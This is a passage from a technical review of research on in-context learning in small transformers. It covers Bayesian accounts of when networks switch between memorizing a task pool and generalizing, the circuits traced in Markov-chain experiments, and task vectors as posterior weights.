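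Neural networks use their data less efficiently, so Wurgaft and colleagues replace *n* with a smaller effective number, γN^(1−α). They start from the common finding that loss falls as a power of training time, with an excess of A/n^α at step *n*. The excess summed over *N* steps grows like N^(1−α), and dividing this sum by the predictor's average loss converts it to a number of observations. The constant γ absorbs the remaining factors.

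This part of the derivation is loose. The sum adds up the excess loss remaining at each training step, although the derivation describes it as the loss that training has removed, so a network whose loss falls faster gets a smaller effective amount of data. The constant γ should also differ between the two predictors, because it contains their average losses. It is safer to read N^(1−α) as an assumption that each further training step adds less evidence than the one before.

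The second term comes from a prior that favours simple predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues give a predictor Q a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K(Q)^β), where K(Q) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that implements it. The term is then

ΔK(D)^β = ln 2 × ( K_M(D)^β − K_G^β )

so despite the notation, the exponent applies to each complexity separately and not to their difference. Carroll and colleagues' formula for regression has the same two parts, but its evidence grows in proportion to the data and its complexity is a property of the network's weights.

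No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimate it by compressing files. For each predictor, they take the Python source code, strip comments and unnecessary spaces, and add any stored numbers the predictor needs. They run four standard compression programs on the result and keep the smallest size. Unlike the generalizing predictor, the memorizing predictor needs a table of all pool tasks. The table consists of random numbers, which barely compress, so the predictor's compressed size grows roughly in proportion to the pool.

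### When the switch comes

The network should be halfway between the predictors when η = 0. Solving for the training time gives

N* = [ ΔK(D)^β / ( γ ΔL(D) ) ]^(1/(1−α))

For example, take urns with eight types of ball and sequences of 128 draws. Extending the earlier approximation for coins to eight types gives the generalizing predictor an expected total regret of about 8.9 nats. The memorizing predictor's is at most ln *D*, and treating that limit as its actual regret gives a loss gap of (8.9 − ln *D*)/128 nats per draw. Suppose each predictor's code compresses to 4,000 bits and each urn in the table adds 256 bits, or 32 for each of its eight proportions. The remaining values, chosen for illustration, are α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and γ = 1.

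| Urns in the pool | Loss gap ΔL | Complexity term | *p* after 10,000 steps | *p* after 100,000 steps | Switch point N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.048 | 1.1 | 0.98 | above 0.99 | 500 |
| 64 | 0.037 | 2.8 | 0.72 | above 0.99 | 5,600 |
| 256 | 0.026 | 5.7 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 48,000 |
| 1,024 | 0.015 | 10.2 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 440,000 |

Going from 64 to 256 urns doubles the complexity term and cuts the loss gap by about 30%. The switch from generalizing to memorizing therefore needs 2.9 times as much effective evidence. Because evidence here grows with the square root of training time, the switch takes 8.6 times as long. In a run of 100,000 steps, the network would memorize with 64 urns, generalize transiently with 256 and appear to generalize permanently with 1,024, even though the formula has no threshold.

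### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ to the networks' predictions, with one set of values for each map of 11 training runs. They fitted them on 80% of the combinations of pool size and training time and held out the rest. An earlier method that fits the mixing weight separately for each combination would need over 900 parameters for many of these maps.

| Setting | Match with the network's predictions, averaged over maps | Correlation between *p* and relative distance |
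|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | Agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Urns | Rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

The results cover 72 maps with different context lengths, task dimensions and network widths. The correlations with relative distance are especially good evidence because the fitting procedure did not use those distances. But the held-back combinations come from the same grid of runs, so they test interpolation more than extrapolation. Rank correlation is also a poor test of confidence, since forecasts of 60:40 and 90:10 rank the outcomes in the same order.

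The formula doesn't apply at the very start of training, when the network resembles neither predictor. For instance, a regression network may at first predict the mean regardless of context. Wurgaft and colleagues exclude this phase with a cut-off based on how closely the best mixture of the two predictors matches the network.

Wurgaft and colleagues also made an exception for three classification maps with 16-dimensional items. With small pools, the networks in these maps were very close to the memorizing predictor, although the memorizing and generalizing predictors had similar losses and compressed sizes. The formula could not reproduce this, so they multiplied the generalizing predictor's code size by five for these maps. This improved the fit, but the formula still gave the memorizing predictor too little weight for some small pools.

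### New predictions and wider networks

The formula makes three predictions about training, which Wurgaft and colleagues tested. The first is that the relative distance follows an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against N^(1−α), and the measured curves have this shape. The formula also implies that the curves end at 1, but with a constant learning rate many level off before reaching it. Lowering the learning rate during training brought some curves closer to 1, although in regression this worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000.

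The second prediction is that behaviour changes quickly near the boundary between the regions. To test it, they calculated the second derivative of the relative distance and report that it is largest there. But they calculated it from logistic curves already fitted to the data, and every logistic curve bends most sharply on either side of its midpoint, so this test adds little to the first one.

The third prediction, that the switch point grows faster than the pool, is more informative. Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on the urn task, using a falling learning rate. They trained for 100,000 steps on pools of up to 128 urns, 2 million steps on 256 urns and 10 million on 512. The switch point did grow faster than the pool. For the two largest pools, the switch came even later than predicted, which they attribute to the falling learning rate losing its effect in long runs.

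They also changed the width of the MLP layers and found that wider networks memorize larger pools. The formula fits this with a smaller β, meaning a weaker penalty on complexity. The effect of width agrees with the higher thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found when they enlarged their small network. Wurgaft and colleagues say that β decays exponentially with width, but they tried only three widths, and many other decreasing curves would fit three points.

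### The dispute over "non-Bayesian"

Raventós and colleagues call their high-diversity networks non-Bayesian because the networks depart from the pool prior. They conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks can't fully explain how transformers solve new tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues answer that such a network can still be rational. A learner that starts with a preference for simple predictors should use ridge regression until the training data provide enough evidence for a predictor that encodes the pool, which takes longer to describe. Raventós and colleagues use "prior" to mean the distribution over tasks that the network uses when it reads a context. Wurgaft and colleagues add a second prior, over predictors, which training updates. The original observation still holds, because a network that follows ridge regression is not using the pool as its prior over tasks.

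Wurgaft and colleagues also say they have refuted the finding by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, more training brings the network closer to ridge regression. Their evidence is that in their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the relative distance keeps rising towards the memorizing predictor. But the absolute distance to ridge regression falls in those runs too. A network can get closer to ridge regression while its relative distance rises. Suppose the two predictors are 1 apart, and a network moves from a distance of 0.5 to 0.4 from ridge regression and from 0.9 to 0.7 from the memorizing predictor. It is now closer to both, but its relative distance has risen from 0.30 to 0.35.

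So the measurements don't contradict what Raventós and colleagues observed, but they cast doubt on the extrapolation that a network above the threshold will never memorize. That doubt is limited because 256 and 512 tasks are far below the thresholds of 2,048 or more in the earlier experiments, where networks with pools that small also moved towards memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues use a weaker criterion, counting a pool as above the threshold if the network keeps generalizing through an ordinary training run.

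The two groups' timing figures need not conflict, because they describe different events. In the earlier experiment, the step at which a network came closest to ridge regression grew only as the pool size to the power 0.47, much more slowly than the switch point in the urn experiment. A network can turn away from ridge regression early and take far longer to get halfway to the memorizing predictor. The formula describes only this halfway point. Its log-odds rise throughout training, so it doesn't cover the earlier phase in which the network approaches ridge regression.

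### Explanation or redescription?

The formula would explain the networks' behaviour if its two constraints, inefficient learning and a preference for short programs, were the actual causes. These constraints have to account for a long delay. In the example with 256 urns, an ideal learner that counts every draw fully and has a prior of 2^(−K) would switch after about 1.7 million draws, or some 210 training steps with 64 sequences each. Wurgaft and colleagues ran their network on 256 urns for 2 million steps to observe the switch. The exponents α and β produce this delay in the formula, and removing either one clearly worsens the fit.

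Both exponents were fitted to the behaviour they are supposed to explain. An independent test would measure α from the network's loss curve and insert it into the formula. The fivefold correction in classification raises a similar problem for the complexity measure, because it suggests that the length of a compressed Python file is a poor guide to what is easy for a transformer to learn. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a simple relation between the two is a crucial limitation.

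Turnbull and Simon (2026) give stronger evidence against file length in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*. They trained 12-layer transformers on regression with pools of 256 tasks and varied the shape of the pool. All pools had a mean of zero and equal, uncorrelated variation in every direction. One consisted of ordinary draws from a normal distribution. The other two were symmetric about zero and had a smaller fourth cumulant, or kurtosis, which measures how far a distribution's tails depart from those of a normal one. It was 0.3 times its original size in one pool and zero in the other.

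All the networks first approached ridge regression. The one trained on normal draws turned towards memorizing first, the one with reduced kurtosis turned later, and the one with zero kurtosis kept generalizing for the whole run. File length does not explain this order. A symmetric pool consists of pairs of opposite tasks, so a program could store half of them and reconstruct the rest, which should make the pool easier to memorize. Symmetry also removes skewness, so the symmetric pools differ from the normal draws in both skewness and kurtosis, but they differ from each other mainly in kurtosis. The shape of the pool therefore affects when memorizing begins, even at a fixed number of tasks.

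Turnbull and Simon predicted this order from a theory of kernel regression, a method that learns a weighted combination of fixed features. They write the memorizing predictor as a sum of polynomials in the numbers that make up the context. A kernel method learns the low-degree terms first:

- The first-degree term applies the average task in the pool to the new input.
- The third-degree term multiplies the new input by Σ y x, the sum over the examples of label times input. This approximates ridge regression when the context is long.
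- The higher terms that pull predictions towards particular pool tasks depend on skewness, kurtosis and further cumulants of the pool.

A normal distribution has no cumulants beyond its mean and covariance, so the predictor for normally distributed tasks lacks the higher terms. On this account, ridge regression is roughly the memorizing predictor without those terms. A network that generalizes has underfitted its training data, and transience occurs when it starts to learn the higher terms. Networks trained on a larger random pool of tasks generalize for longer because the pool's statistics are closer to those of a normal distribution.

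Turnbull and Simon chose four tasks in three dimensions, with a mean of zero and equal variation in all directions. A network with fixed random features generalized almost perfectly from these four tasks and had not memorized them after a billion training examples. This is hard to reconcile with any account in which the number of tasks determines whether a network generalizes or memorizes.

Their theory also has weaknesses. With 16 examples in eight dimensions, the third-degree term recovers on average only 64% of the true weight vector, so it only roughly approximates ridge regression at the context lengths in these experiments. The theory covers only regression with normally distributed inputs, and for transformers it predicts the order of events but not their timing. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula predicts the timing better and also covers urns and classification. For now, it describes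 very well when networks switch, though its explanation of why they switch is doubtful.

### What sequences from pool tasks leave open

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula only on sequences from pool tasks and list new tasks as future work. The restriction matters because the Bayesian argument has a gap. In their model the weight *p* depends only on training, not on the context. But a Bayesian predictor that is uncertain whether to use M or G should also use the context to infer which is forecasting better, as the two-level predictors for task families do.

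The pool of three coins, with biases 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, shows why pool sequences can't reveal whether the weight is fixed or updated by the context. Suppose training has left *p* at 0.99. On a typical sequence from the 0.5 coin, with 100 heads in 200 tosses, both predictors forecast 0.50, so their weights don't affect the result. If a new coin lands heads 140 times in 200, the memorizing predictor forecasts 0.50 and the generalizing one 0.70. With a fixed weight, the network's forecast is 0.50. With an updated weight, it would be 0.70, because the tosses favour the generalizing predictor by more than 3 million to 1, which outweighs the 99 to 1 from training.

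The existing results for small task pools favour either a fixed weight or training odds too extreme for the context to overturn. Raventós and colleagues' networks trained on up to 64 tasks still failed on new tasks after 15 examples. Aswadi and colleagues trained a network on eight urns, gave it 16 draws from a new urn, and recovered its posterior from its own continuations. The posterior still resembled that of the memorizing predictor.

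The same experiments suggest that the weight varies within a sequence. As the pool of urns grew, the posterior recovered from long continuations shifted towards the generalizing predictor, but the forecasts for the first 16 draws did not. Aswadi and colleagues attribute this difference to the network being closer to the memorizing predictor early in a sequence. A single weight for all positions can fit the average over a long sequence and still be wrong at the beginning, where the prior matters most.

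### Two predictors or one?

A perfect fit to the forecasts would not show that the network contains two predictors and mixes their outputs. If Turnbull and Simon are right, the network has a single function that gains terms during training. Adding those terms also moves it from ridge regression to the memorizing predictor, so the relative distance rises in much the same way. The two accounts would differ in how far the network is from the straight line between the predictors, which the relative distance does not measure.

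Regression reveals even less about the prior, because the network outputs a single number. Aswadi and colleagues give an example with two weights and one observation, in which both inputs are 1 and the label is 1. Under a normal prior, the posterior has a single peak where both weights are 0.5. Under a prior that favors weights of zero, one weight is probably near 1 and the other near 0, but the mean of each is still 0.5. For new inputs of 1 and −1, the label is probably near 0 under the first prior and near 1 or −1 under the second. The mean is 0 under both, so a network trained on squared error would output 0 in either case.

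Aswadi and colleagues trained a regression network to output a full distribution and recovered its posterior for new tasks. With eight training tasks and eight examples of the new one, the posterior matched neither reference predictor. Their method assumes that the network's continuations behave, in the long run, as if the order of the examples didn't matter, so they can't tell whether the network really departed from both predictors or the method fails on such contexts.

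Other work, such as *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, explains the same transitions by a race between separate circuits in the network. Wurgaft and colleagues' urn network also shows transience, but it has only one layer, so it can't form the usual induction head, which needs two. A race in that network would have to involve a different pair of circuits, and forecasts alone can't identify them.

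## Markov chains: the circuits behind memorizing and generalizing

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Cole Gibson, Wenping Cui and Gautam Reddy looked for separate memorizing and generalizing circuits in small transformers trained on a finite pool of Markov chains. Each chain had ten states, and they drew every row of its transition matrix uniformly from all possible distributions over those states. The main networks had two layers, each with one attention head and one MLP, and a 64-dimensional residual stream. The training sequences were up to 256 states long and came from pools of 8 to 1,024 chains.

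### Four strategies

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) first described the four strategies that account for these networks' predictions. A network can memorize or generalize, using the frequencies of either single states or pairs of consecutive states.

| Strategy | Use of the context | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state generalizing | Counts how often each state has occurred | (count of the state + 1) / (length + 10) |
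| Pair generalizing | Counts which states have followed the current state | (count of the transition + 1) / (transitions out of the current state + 10) |
| Single-state memorizing | Weights each pool chain by how well its long-run state frequencies fit | Weighted average of the chains' rows for the current state |
| Pair memorizing | Weights each pool chain by how probable it makes the observed transitions | Weighted average of the chains' rows for the current state |

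Pair generalizing and pair memorizing are the same as the generalizing and memorizing predictors in the earlier experiments. The single-state strategies ignore the order of the context, which loses information. Gibson and colleagues call all four strategies Bayesian, but this is only roughly true of single-state generalizing. A ten-state chain visits its states fairly evenly in the long run, and by a rough calculation, representing that prior would take about ten pseudo-counts per state instead of one.

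Confidence grows at very different rates under these strategies. On average, each observed transition favours the true chain over another randomly drawn chain by 0.9 nats. A single state provides about a tenth as much evidence, because the chains' long-run frequencies are similar. In Gibson and colleagues' calculations for 128 chains, pair memorizing comes close to its best performance after about 100 states, and single-state memorizing after about 1,000. Pair generalizing needs about 10,000 states to forecast as well as pair memorizing, because it estimates each row of the transition matrix separately. After 256 states, the current state has occurred only about 25 times, so the prior weight is still 10/35, or 0.29.

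Early in training, all the networks generalize from single-state frequencies. With few chains in the pool, they then start to memorize, first from single states and gradually from pairs of states. With many chains, they switch abruptly to generalizing from pairs. At intermediate pool sizes, they make the same abrupt switch but later start memorizing from pairs, the same transience seen with regression and urns.

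Park and colleagues observed these stages in two-layer transformers trained on 4 to 2,048 chains. At each checkpoint, they fitted a weighted average of the four strategies to the network's predictions, and it matched them almost perfectly. When they made the residual stream four times as wide, pair generalizing first appeared with 1,024 chains instead of 64. They suggest that a larger network memorizes faster.

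They also report that pair generalizing almost never appeared for chains with only two states, even with 2,048 chains in the pool. This result is hard to interpret because, as with a large pool of coins, the two kinds of forecast nearly agree. The 2,048 chains are spaced about 0.02 apart in each of the two free parameters, while a sequence of 512 states determines each transition probability only to within about 0.03.

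### Tracing the connections

Each component's input from the residual stream is a sum with one term for each earlier component. Gibson and colleagues treated each term as an edge in a graph. They also separated the queries, keys and values of the attention heads, which gave 23 edges.

To measure an edge's importance, Gibson and colleagues ran the network on 512 sequences and recorded the vector each edge carried. They then replaced one edge's vector with its average over those sequences and ran the network again. This removes the information specific to each sequence but keeps what is typical of the input. If the forecasts barely change, the network doesn't need the information on that edge. They measured the change by KL divergence and kept the edges whose normalized importance was above 0.25.

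This cut-off is arbitrary, and testing edges one at a time can miss pairs that substitute for each other. So they also removed all the discarded edges at once, checked how well the remaining circuit predicted, and added or deleted single edges where this helped. They traced the generalizing circuits in a network trained on 1,024 chains and the memorizing circuits in one trained on 32, and each strategy needed only a few edges. In networks that memorized 64 or 128 chains, the same small memorizing circuit predicted poorly, and many more edges were needed. The simple description of memorizing below therefore fits small pools best.

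### An induction head that estimates frequencies

The circuit for pair generalizing is an induction head. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, call this version statistical because it averages over all earlier occurrences of the current state. They trained attention-only transformers on chains with two or three states, drawing a new chain for every sequence, and proved that two layers are enough to obtain the transition frequencies:

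1. In the first layer, each position attends to the position before it and copies that state into an unused part of its own residual stream. Each position then contains a pair, the previous state and its own.
2. In the second layer, the current state serves as the query. It matches the positions whose stored previous state is the same as the current state.
3. The head divides its attention equally among these matches and averages the states it finds there.

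In the sequence 3, 7, 3, 1, 3, 7, 2, 3, the current state is 3, and the states that followed earlier 3s are 7, 1 and 7. The head's average is 2/3 for state 7 and 1/3 for state 1. With ten possible states, the Bayesian forecast is much closer to uniform, at 3/13 for state 7, 2/13 for state 1 and 1/13 for each of the others. As with coins, the head's average alone doesn't determine the weight on the prior, since the average would be the same if there were 300 earlier 3s, with 200 followed by 7 and 100 by 1.

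Gibson and colleagues found the same two steps in their network. They also found that the queries, keys and values passed mainly through the first layer's MLP, which the construction doesn't require.

The circuit works only when both halves are in place, which helps explain why it forms so suddenly. Gibson and colleagues reduced the problem to two numbers, the first layer's preference for the previous state and the second layer's preference for matching states. To a first approximation, the loss improves with the product of the two, so when both are zero, changing only one doesn't improve it. Two weak statistical regularities get learning started. One is that a chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, which makes attending to the previous state marginally useful even without the second layer. Both preferences then grow slowly until the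 softmax makes attention concentrate and the loss drops sharply.

They tested this by resampling the second-to-last state of each sequence, which removes the tendency to return. As the theory predicts, the preference for the previous state then grew with the square of training time instead of linearly. The theory also predicts how the waiting time depends on sequence length. This held with plain gradient descent and a simple position encoding but failed with rotary position encoding, which the main networks use, so the theory explains why the switch is sudden better than it explains when the switch happens.

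A simpler strategy can also delay learning a better one. When Edelman and colleagues trained some networks on chains whose single-state frequencies carry no useful information, the networks learned the pair statistics much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

### A circuit that recognizes the chain

Pair memorizing needs both MLPs as well as both attention heads. Gibson and colleagues call this circuit a task recognition head, and it has three stages. First, the first attention head supplies the previous state, as in the induction head, and the first MLP turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ. The second attention head then spreads its attention over the whole context and averages these vectors into a task vector φ:

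φ = (1/n) × sum over i of λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

Finally, the second MLP combines the task vector with the current state and outputs the matching chain's forecast.

The first MLP is necessary because the encoding of pairs has to be nonlinear. If λ were the sum of one vector for the first state and another for the second, the average would depend only on how often each state occurs. The sequences ABABABAB and AABBAABB would then have nearly the same task vector, although their transitions are different.

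Averaging over pairs fits Bayesian inference well, because each transition adds one term to a chain's log-likelihood. If the pair vectors contained these terms, the pooled vector would contain each chain's average log-likelihood per transition. To get the posterior, the network would still have to multiply these averages by the number of transitions. An average advantage of 0.5 nats per transition means odds of 12 to 1 after 5 transitions but 22,000 to 1 after 20. The three-stage formula doesn't include the number of transitions, so on its own it explains how the network ranks the chains but not how its confidence grows.

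### Transplanting a task vector

To test whether the task vector selects the chain, Gibson and colleagues ran a network on sequences from chain A and recorded the output of the second attention head at every position. They then ran it on sequences from chain B, but overwrote that head's output with the recorded vectors. The network's forecasts followed chain A's transition matrix, using the row for the current state in the B sequence. For example, if state 3 usually leads to 7 in chain A and to 1 in chain B, the network would forecast mostly 7 after a 3 in the B sequence.

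The transplant also worked in the networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, where the small circuit had predicted poorly, so the task vector is more general than the rest of that circuit. A similar transplant worked for single-state memorizing, where the vector comes from the first attention head. These results are strong causal evidence that the network infers the chain and reads the current state through separate pathways.

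The transplant can't show what information the vector contains. It might hold probabilities for the pool chains, or it might summarize the observed pair frequencies and leave the second MLP to work out the chain. To distinguish between these possibilities, Gibson and colleagues trained one linear decoder to recover the chain's identity from the task vector and another to recover the pair frequencies. Each kind of information partly reveals the other, so they needed two baselines for each decoder. One used vectors optimized for the quantity in question, and the other used vectors optimized for the opposite quantity:

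score = (loss with the network's vectors − loss with the right vectors) / (loss with the opposite vectors − loss with the right vectors)

A score of 0 means that the network's vectors are as good as vectors made for the purpose, and a score of 1 means that they contain no more information than expected as a by-product. The score for pair frequencies was above 1 in every network tested. The score for the chain's identity was below 1 as long as the pool was small enough for the network's width.

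Gibson and colleagues conclude from this that the vector represents the posterior over chains. The scores are clearly better evidence for identity than for raw frequencies, but a vector can identify the right chain and still encode it with too much or too little certainty. Comparing the decoded probabilities with the exact posterior at each position would test more directly whether those probabilities rise at the right rate.

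### The first threshold: a race between circuits

The induction head forms only when the pool has more than about 94 chains. Near this threshold, most networks either form the head or don't, and few end up in between. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains with different random seeds. Some formed an induction head early, and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps. Wurgaft and colleagues' trade-off between loss and complexity predicts a single outcome for each pool size and training time, so it can't reproduce this difference between seeds.

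Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, found a related effect in attention-only transformers. When several circuits could solve the same in-context task, the initial weights determined which one the network learned, with sharp boundaries between the regions of initial weights that led to each circuit. Their analysis describes training within a small set of weight configurations. They prove that a network that starts in this set stays in it, and their experiments suggest, but do not prove, that ordinary networks move towards it.

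A race between the two circuits would explain the split. The time it takes to form an induction head hardly depends on the size of the pool, whereas memorizing takes longer with more chains. Whichever circuit forms first then weakens the training signal for the other. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* had already described competition between a suddenly formed induction head and memorized answers. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) developed this idea into a quantitative theory and contrasted it with the view that networks generalize because they lack the capacity to memorize.

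Their network had to label an item after seeing 100 labelled items, one of which was identical to it. In the simplified version, an MLP memorizes the labels, an attention head copies the right label from the context, and the network adds their logits. At first, the attention head learns at a rate proportional to the probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label. This probability is 0.5 before the MLP has memorized anything. By the time it falls to 0.05, the head learns ten times more slowly. If the MLP memorizes every label before the head learns to copy, copying never develops.

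For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues use a weighted average of probabilities instead. Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that two circuits give to the actual next state, and let the gate ϑ be the weight on the first:

forecast = ϑa + (1 − ϑ)b,  loss = −log [ ϑa + (1 − ϑ)b ]

Gradient descent moves the gate in the direction that lowers the loss:

change in ϑ ∝ (a − b) / [ ϑa + (1 − ϑ)b ]

The gate therefore shifts towards whichever circuit forecasts better at the moment. Differentiating with respect to the first circuit's own weights gives the gradient that the circuit would have by itself, multiplied by

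ϑa / [ ϑa + (1 − ϑ)b ]

By Bayes' rule, this factor is the posterior probability of the first circuit after the next state has appeared, with ϑ as the prior. If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.2, the second circuit learns at a third of its normal rate when the gate is at 0.5, and at about 5% of that rate once the gate has moved to 0.9. If the gate adjusts faster than the circuits improve, a small early lead can become decisive, even when the trailing circuit would eventually have been better. But even with the gate at 0.9, the trailing circuit still learns at 18% of its normal rate for states where *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.4, which gives memorizing a way to catch up later.

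Gibson and colleagues tested the race between memorizing and generalizing directly in two experiments. They first cut the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous state to a tenth, without changing how the network computes its forecasts. This slowed the induction head, and the threshold roughly doubled. In the second experiment, they sped up memorizing by giving the second MLP the true identity of the chain, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

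The first experiment is more convincing because slowing the induction head moved the threshold without changing the loss of either strategy. This is evidence against the explanation that the network simply settles on the strategy with the lower loss, which is single-state memorizing for small pools and pair generalizing for large ones. The second experiment changes more than speed, since supplying the identity also makes memorizing more accurate because the network no longer has to infer the chain.

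### Does the gate respond to the context?

Like the weight *p* in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, ϑ is set by training and has the same value for every sequence. If the context also updated it by Bayes' rule, the result would be:

log-odds after n states = log [ ϑ / (1 − ϑ) ] + sum over i of log( aᵢ / bᵢ )

As in the example with three coins, the difference matters most for tasks outside the pool. I calculate roughly that, with about 100 chains in the pool, 256 states from a new chain favour pair generalizing over pair memorizing by around 100 nats. Training odds of a million to one against pair generalizing amount to about 14 nats, so the context would outweigh them within the first 100 states.

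An experiment by Park and colleagues suggests this doesn't happen. They fitted the weights of the four strategies on sequences from pool chains, then used the same weights to predict the network's performance on new chains. The predictions reproduced both the improvement when pair generalizing appeared and the later decline. If the network had put more weight on generalizing for new chains, its loss on them would have been lower than predicted. However, each fit averages over a whole sequence, so it could miss a moderate change in the weights between early and late positions.

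The circuits may explain this rigidity. Below the first threshold, the network never forms an induction head, so it has nothing to switch to. Above it, a network that later memorizes has to repurpose its only second-layer head. The induction head concentrates attention on a few matching positions, while the task recognition head spreads it over the whole context, and one head can't fully do both at the same position. In Gibson and colleagues' networks, attention to matching positions was low once pair memorizing had taken over. Training seems to have removed the generalizing circuit rather than given it a low weight, in which case further evidence can't make the network use it again. The gate equation is only an intuitive model, since no single component of the network corresponds to ϑ.

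### The second threshold: limited storage

Above 94 chains, the induction head comes first, but memorizing may still follow. Gibson and colleagues measured the time from the induction head's appearance until the training loss fell below the level that pair generalizing can reach, which is possible only with some memorizing. This time grew steeply with pool size, and they fitted the formula

time ∝ (7,000 − number of chains)^(−2)

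together with a linear offset. Apart from the offset, the time quadruples between 1,000 and 4,000 chains, rises another ninefold by 6,000, and becomes infinite at 7,000. Above that number, they propose, the network generalizes permanently.

They also counted how many pool chains each network had memorized, treating a chain as memorized if the network's loss on it was at least 0.001 nats lower than that of pair generalizing. When the pool had more than about 256 chains, networks memorized only part of it, and a straight line through the memorized shares reaches zero at about 5,000 chains. The two estimates agree fairly well, but both are extrapolations. A run of limited length can't distinguish very slow memorizing from none, so the evidence for this threshold is much weaker than for the first.

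The proposed cause is limited storage, and a rough count makes it plausible. A ten-state chain has 90 free probabilities, so 256 chains have about 23,000, fewer than the roughly 33,000 weights in the second MLP. A pool of 7,000 chains has 630,000, seven times the number of weights in both layers together.

To find the bottleneck, Gibson and colleagues built a simplified task recognition circuit in which they could vary each stage. Making the first MLP deeper had almost no effect on the number of chains at which memorizing stopped helping. Removing one of the second MLP's two hidden layers reduced that number about tenfold, and narrowing the task vector also reduced it. So the circuit encodes the transitions easily but has difficulty retrieving the right chain's probabilities.

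With a wide task vector and a very large pool, the stripped-down circuit also learned to generalize, although it can't form an induction head. A vector with about 100 dimensions can hold all the transition frequencies, and the second MLP can read the relevant ones from it. So a circuit that combines the context into one vector doesn't necessarily memorize.

The threshold Raventós and colleagues found in regression is also of this second kind, but their comparison of network sizes made storage a less likely explanation for it.

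### Strategies that share parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that competing strategies can share parts and help each other form, whereas the race and the gate equation treat the competing circuits as largely separate. The team trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on images of handwritten characters from 12,800 classes. Each sequence contained two labelled characters, followed by an unlabelled one from one of the same two classes.

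A network can solve this by copying the label of the matching character in the context. It can also recall the label it learned for that class in training, but Singh and colleagues unexpectedly found that their networks could use the recalled label only if it was one of the two labels in the context. To see which strategy dominated, the researchers swapped the two labels in the context. The networks followed the swapped labels early in training but later gave the ones they had learned.

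In both strategies, the second layer attends to a label and copies it, while the first layer determines which label. To copy from the context, first-layer heads attend to the previous token, which connects each label with the character before it. For recall, they attend from each token to itself. When Singh and colleagues froze the first layer at some stage of training, the network's behaviour stopped changing. When they took versions of the network from after the initial phase and replaced the second layer with the one from the end of training, behaviour hardly changed.

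Singh and colleagues then trained networks on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, so that only copying from the context could work. Networks trained from scratch made little progress for a long time. Those given a second layer from the end of ordinary training, when recall had taken over, learned quickly. That layer might have helped only because the network had once copied from the context, so they repeated the experiment with second layers from a run in which only recall could work. These layers helped only if they were taken after roughly 10 to 32 million training sequences. Partly learned recall therefore makes copying easier to learn, but fully learned recall prevents it.

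In the Markov networks, the shared part is in the first layer instead. Pair generalizing and pair memorizing both need each position to attend to the previous state, but their second layers attend differently. Separate circuits are therefore a more realistic assumption at the first threshold, where pair generalizing competes with single-state memorizing, than in the later change from one pair strategy to the other. Transplanting the first layer, as Singh and colleagues did with the second, could show whether an existing induction head makes the chains easier to memorize.

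Singh and colleagues also made copying from the context persist to the end of training by using exactly the same drawing for the matching character. Their ordinary data used a different drawing from the same class, which made matching harder. With identical drawings, copying became as accurate as recall. So the faster strategy stays if the slower one can't achieve a lower loss. For a small pool of Markov chains, memorizing keeps its advantage until the context is thousands of states long.

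## Dice, regression and Markov chains: task vectors as posterior weights

The transplants in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* showed that a vector inside the network selects the Markov chain, but they did not show whether that vector encodes the right degree of certainty. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) tested this by comparing internal vectors with the exact posterior at each position in the context.

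The experiments used small transformers trained on rolls of six-sided dice with unknown biases, linear regression with six weights, and Markov chains with six states. The dice's biases and the rows of the Markov chains' transition matrices were drawn uniformly from all possible probability distributions, and the regression weights were drawn from a normal distribution. The networks had six layers, or 16 for regression, and a 128-dimensional residual stream. In the first tests, the pool held only three tasks, all equally common.

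### A hidden state as a weighted average

A hidden state is the vector in the residual stream at one position after a given layer. To obtain a task's vector, Yan and colleagues average the hidden states late in many sequences from that task, where the posterior is nearly certain, and subtract the average over all tasks. Each task thus has one fixed vector θ, and the vectors sum to zero. They propose that

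hidden state ≈ mean + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + token term

The mean depends only on the position, and the token term depends only on the current token. The weights β are nonnegative and sum to one, so the task part of the state lies in a triangle with the three task vectors at its corners. The central claim is that each β is close to the posterior probability of its task.

For Gibson and colleagues' Markov circuit, "task vector" meant the running summary of one context, but other researchers use the term differently. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) treats a task vector as a single example that combines all the examples in the prompt. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, also trained transformers from scratch and found that ordinary training can leave task vectors noisy.

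The triangle resembles an earlier result, recounted in *Beliefs in feedback* (2026). In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues showed that the residual stream of a small transformer contains a linear image of the exact beliefs about a source's hidden state. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) warns that the shape alone proves little, because features can fill a triangle even when a state's place in it carries no extra predictive information. A convincing test therefore has to both compare the weights with a known posterior and change them.

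### From uniform weights to near certainty

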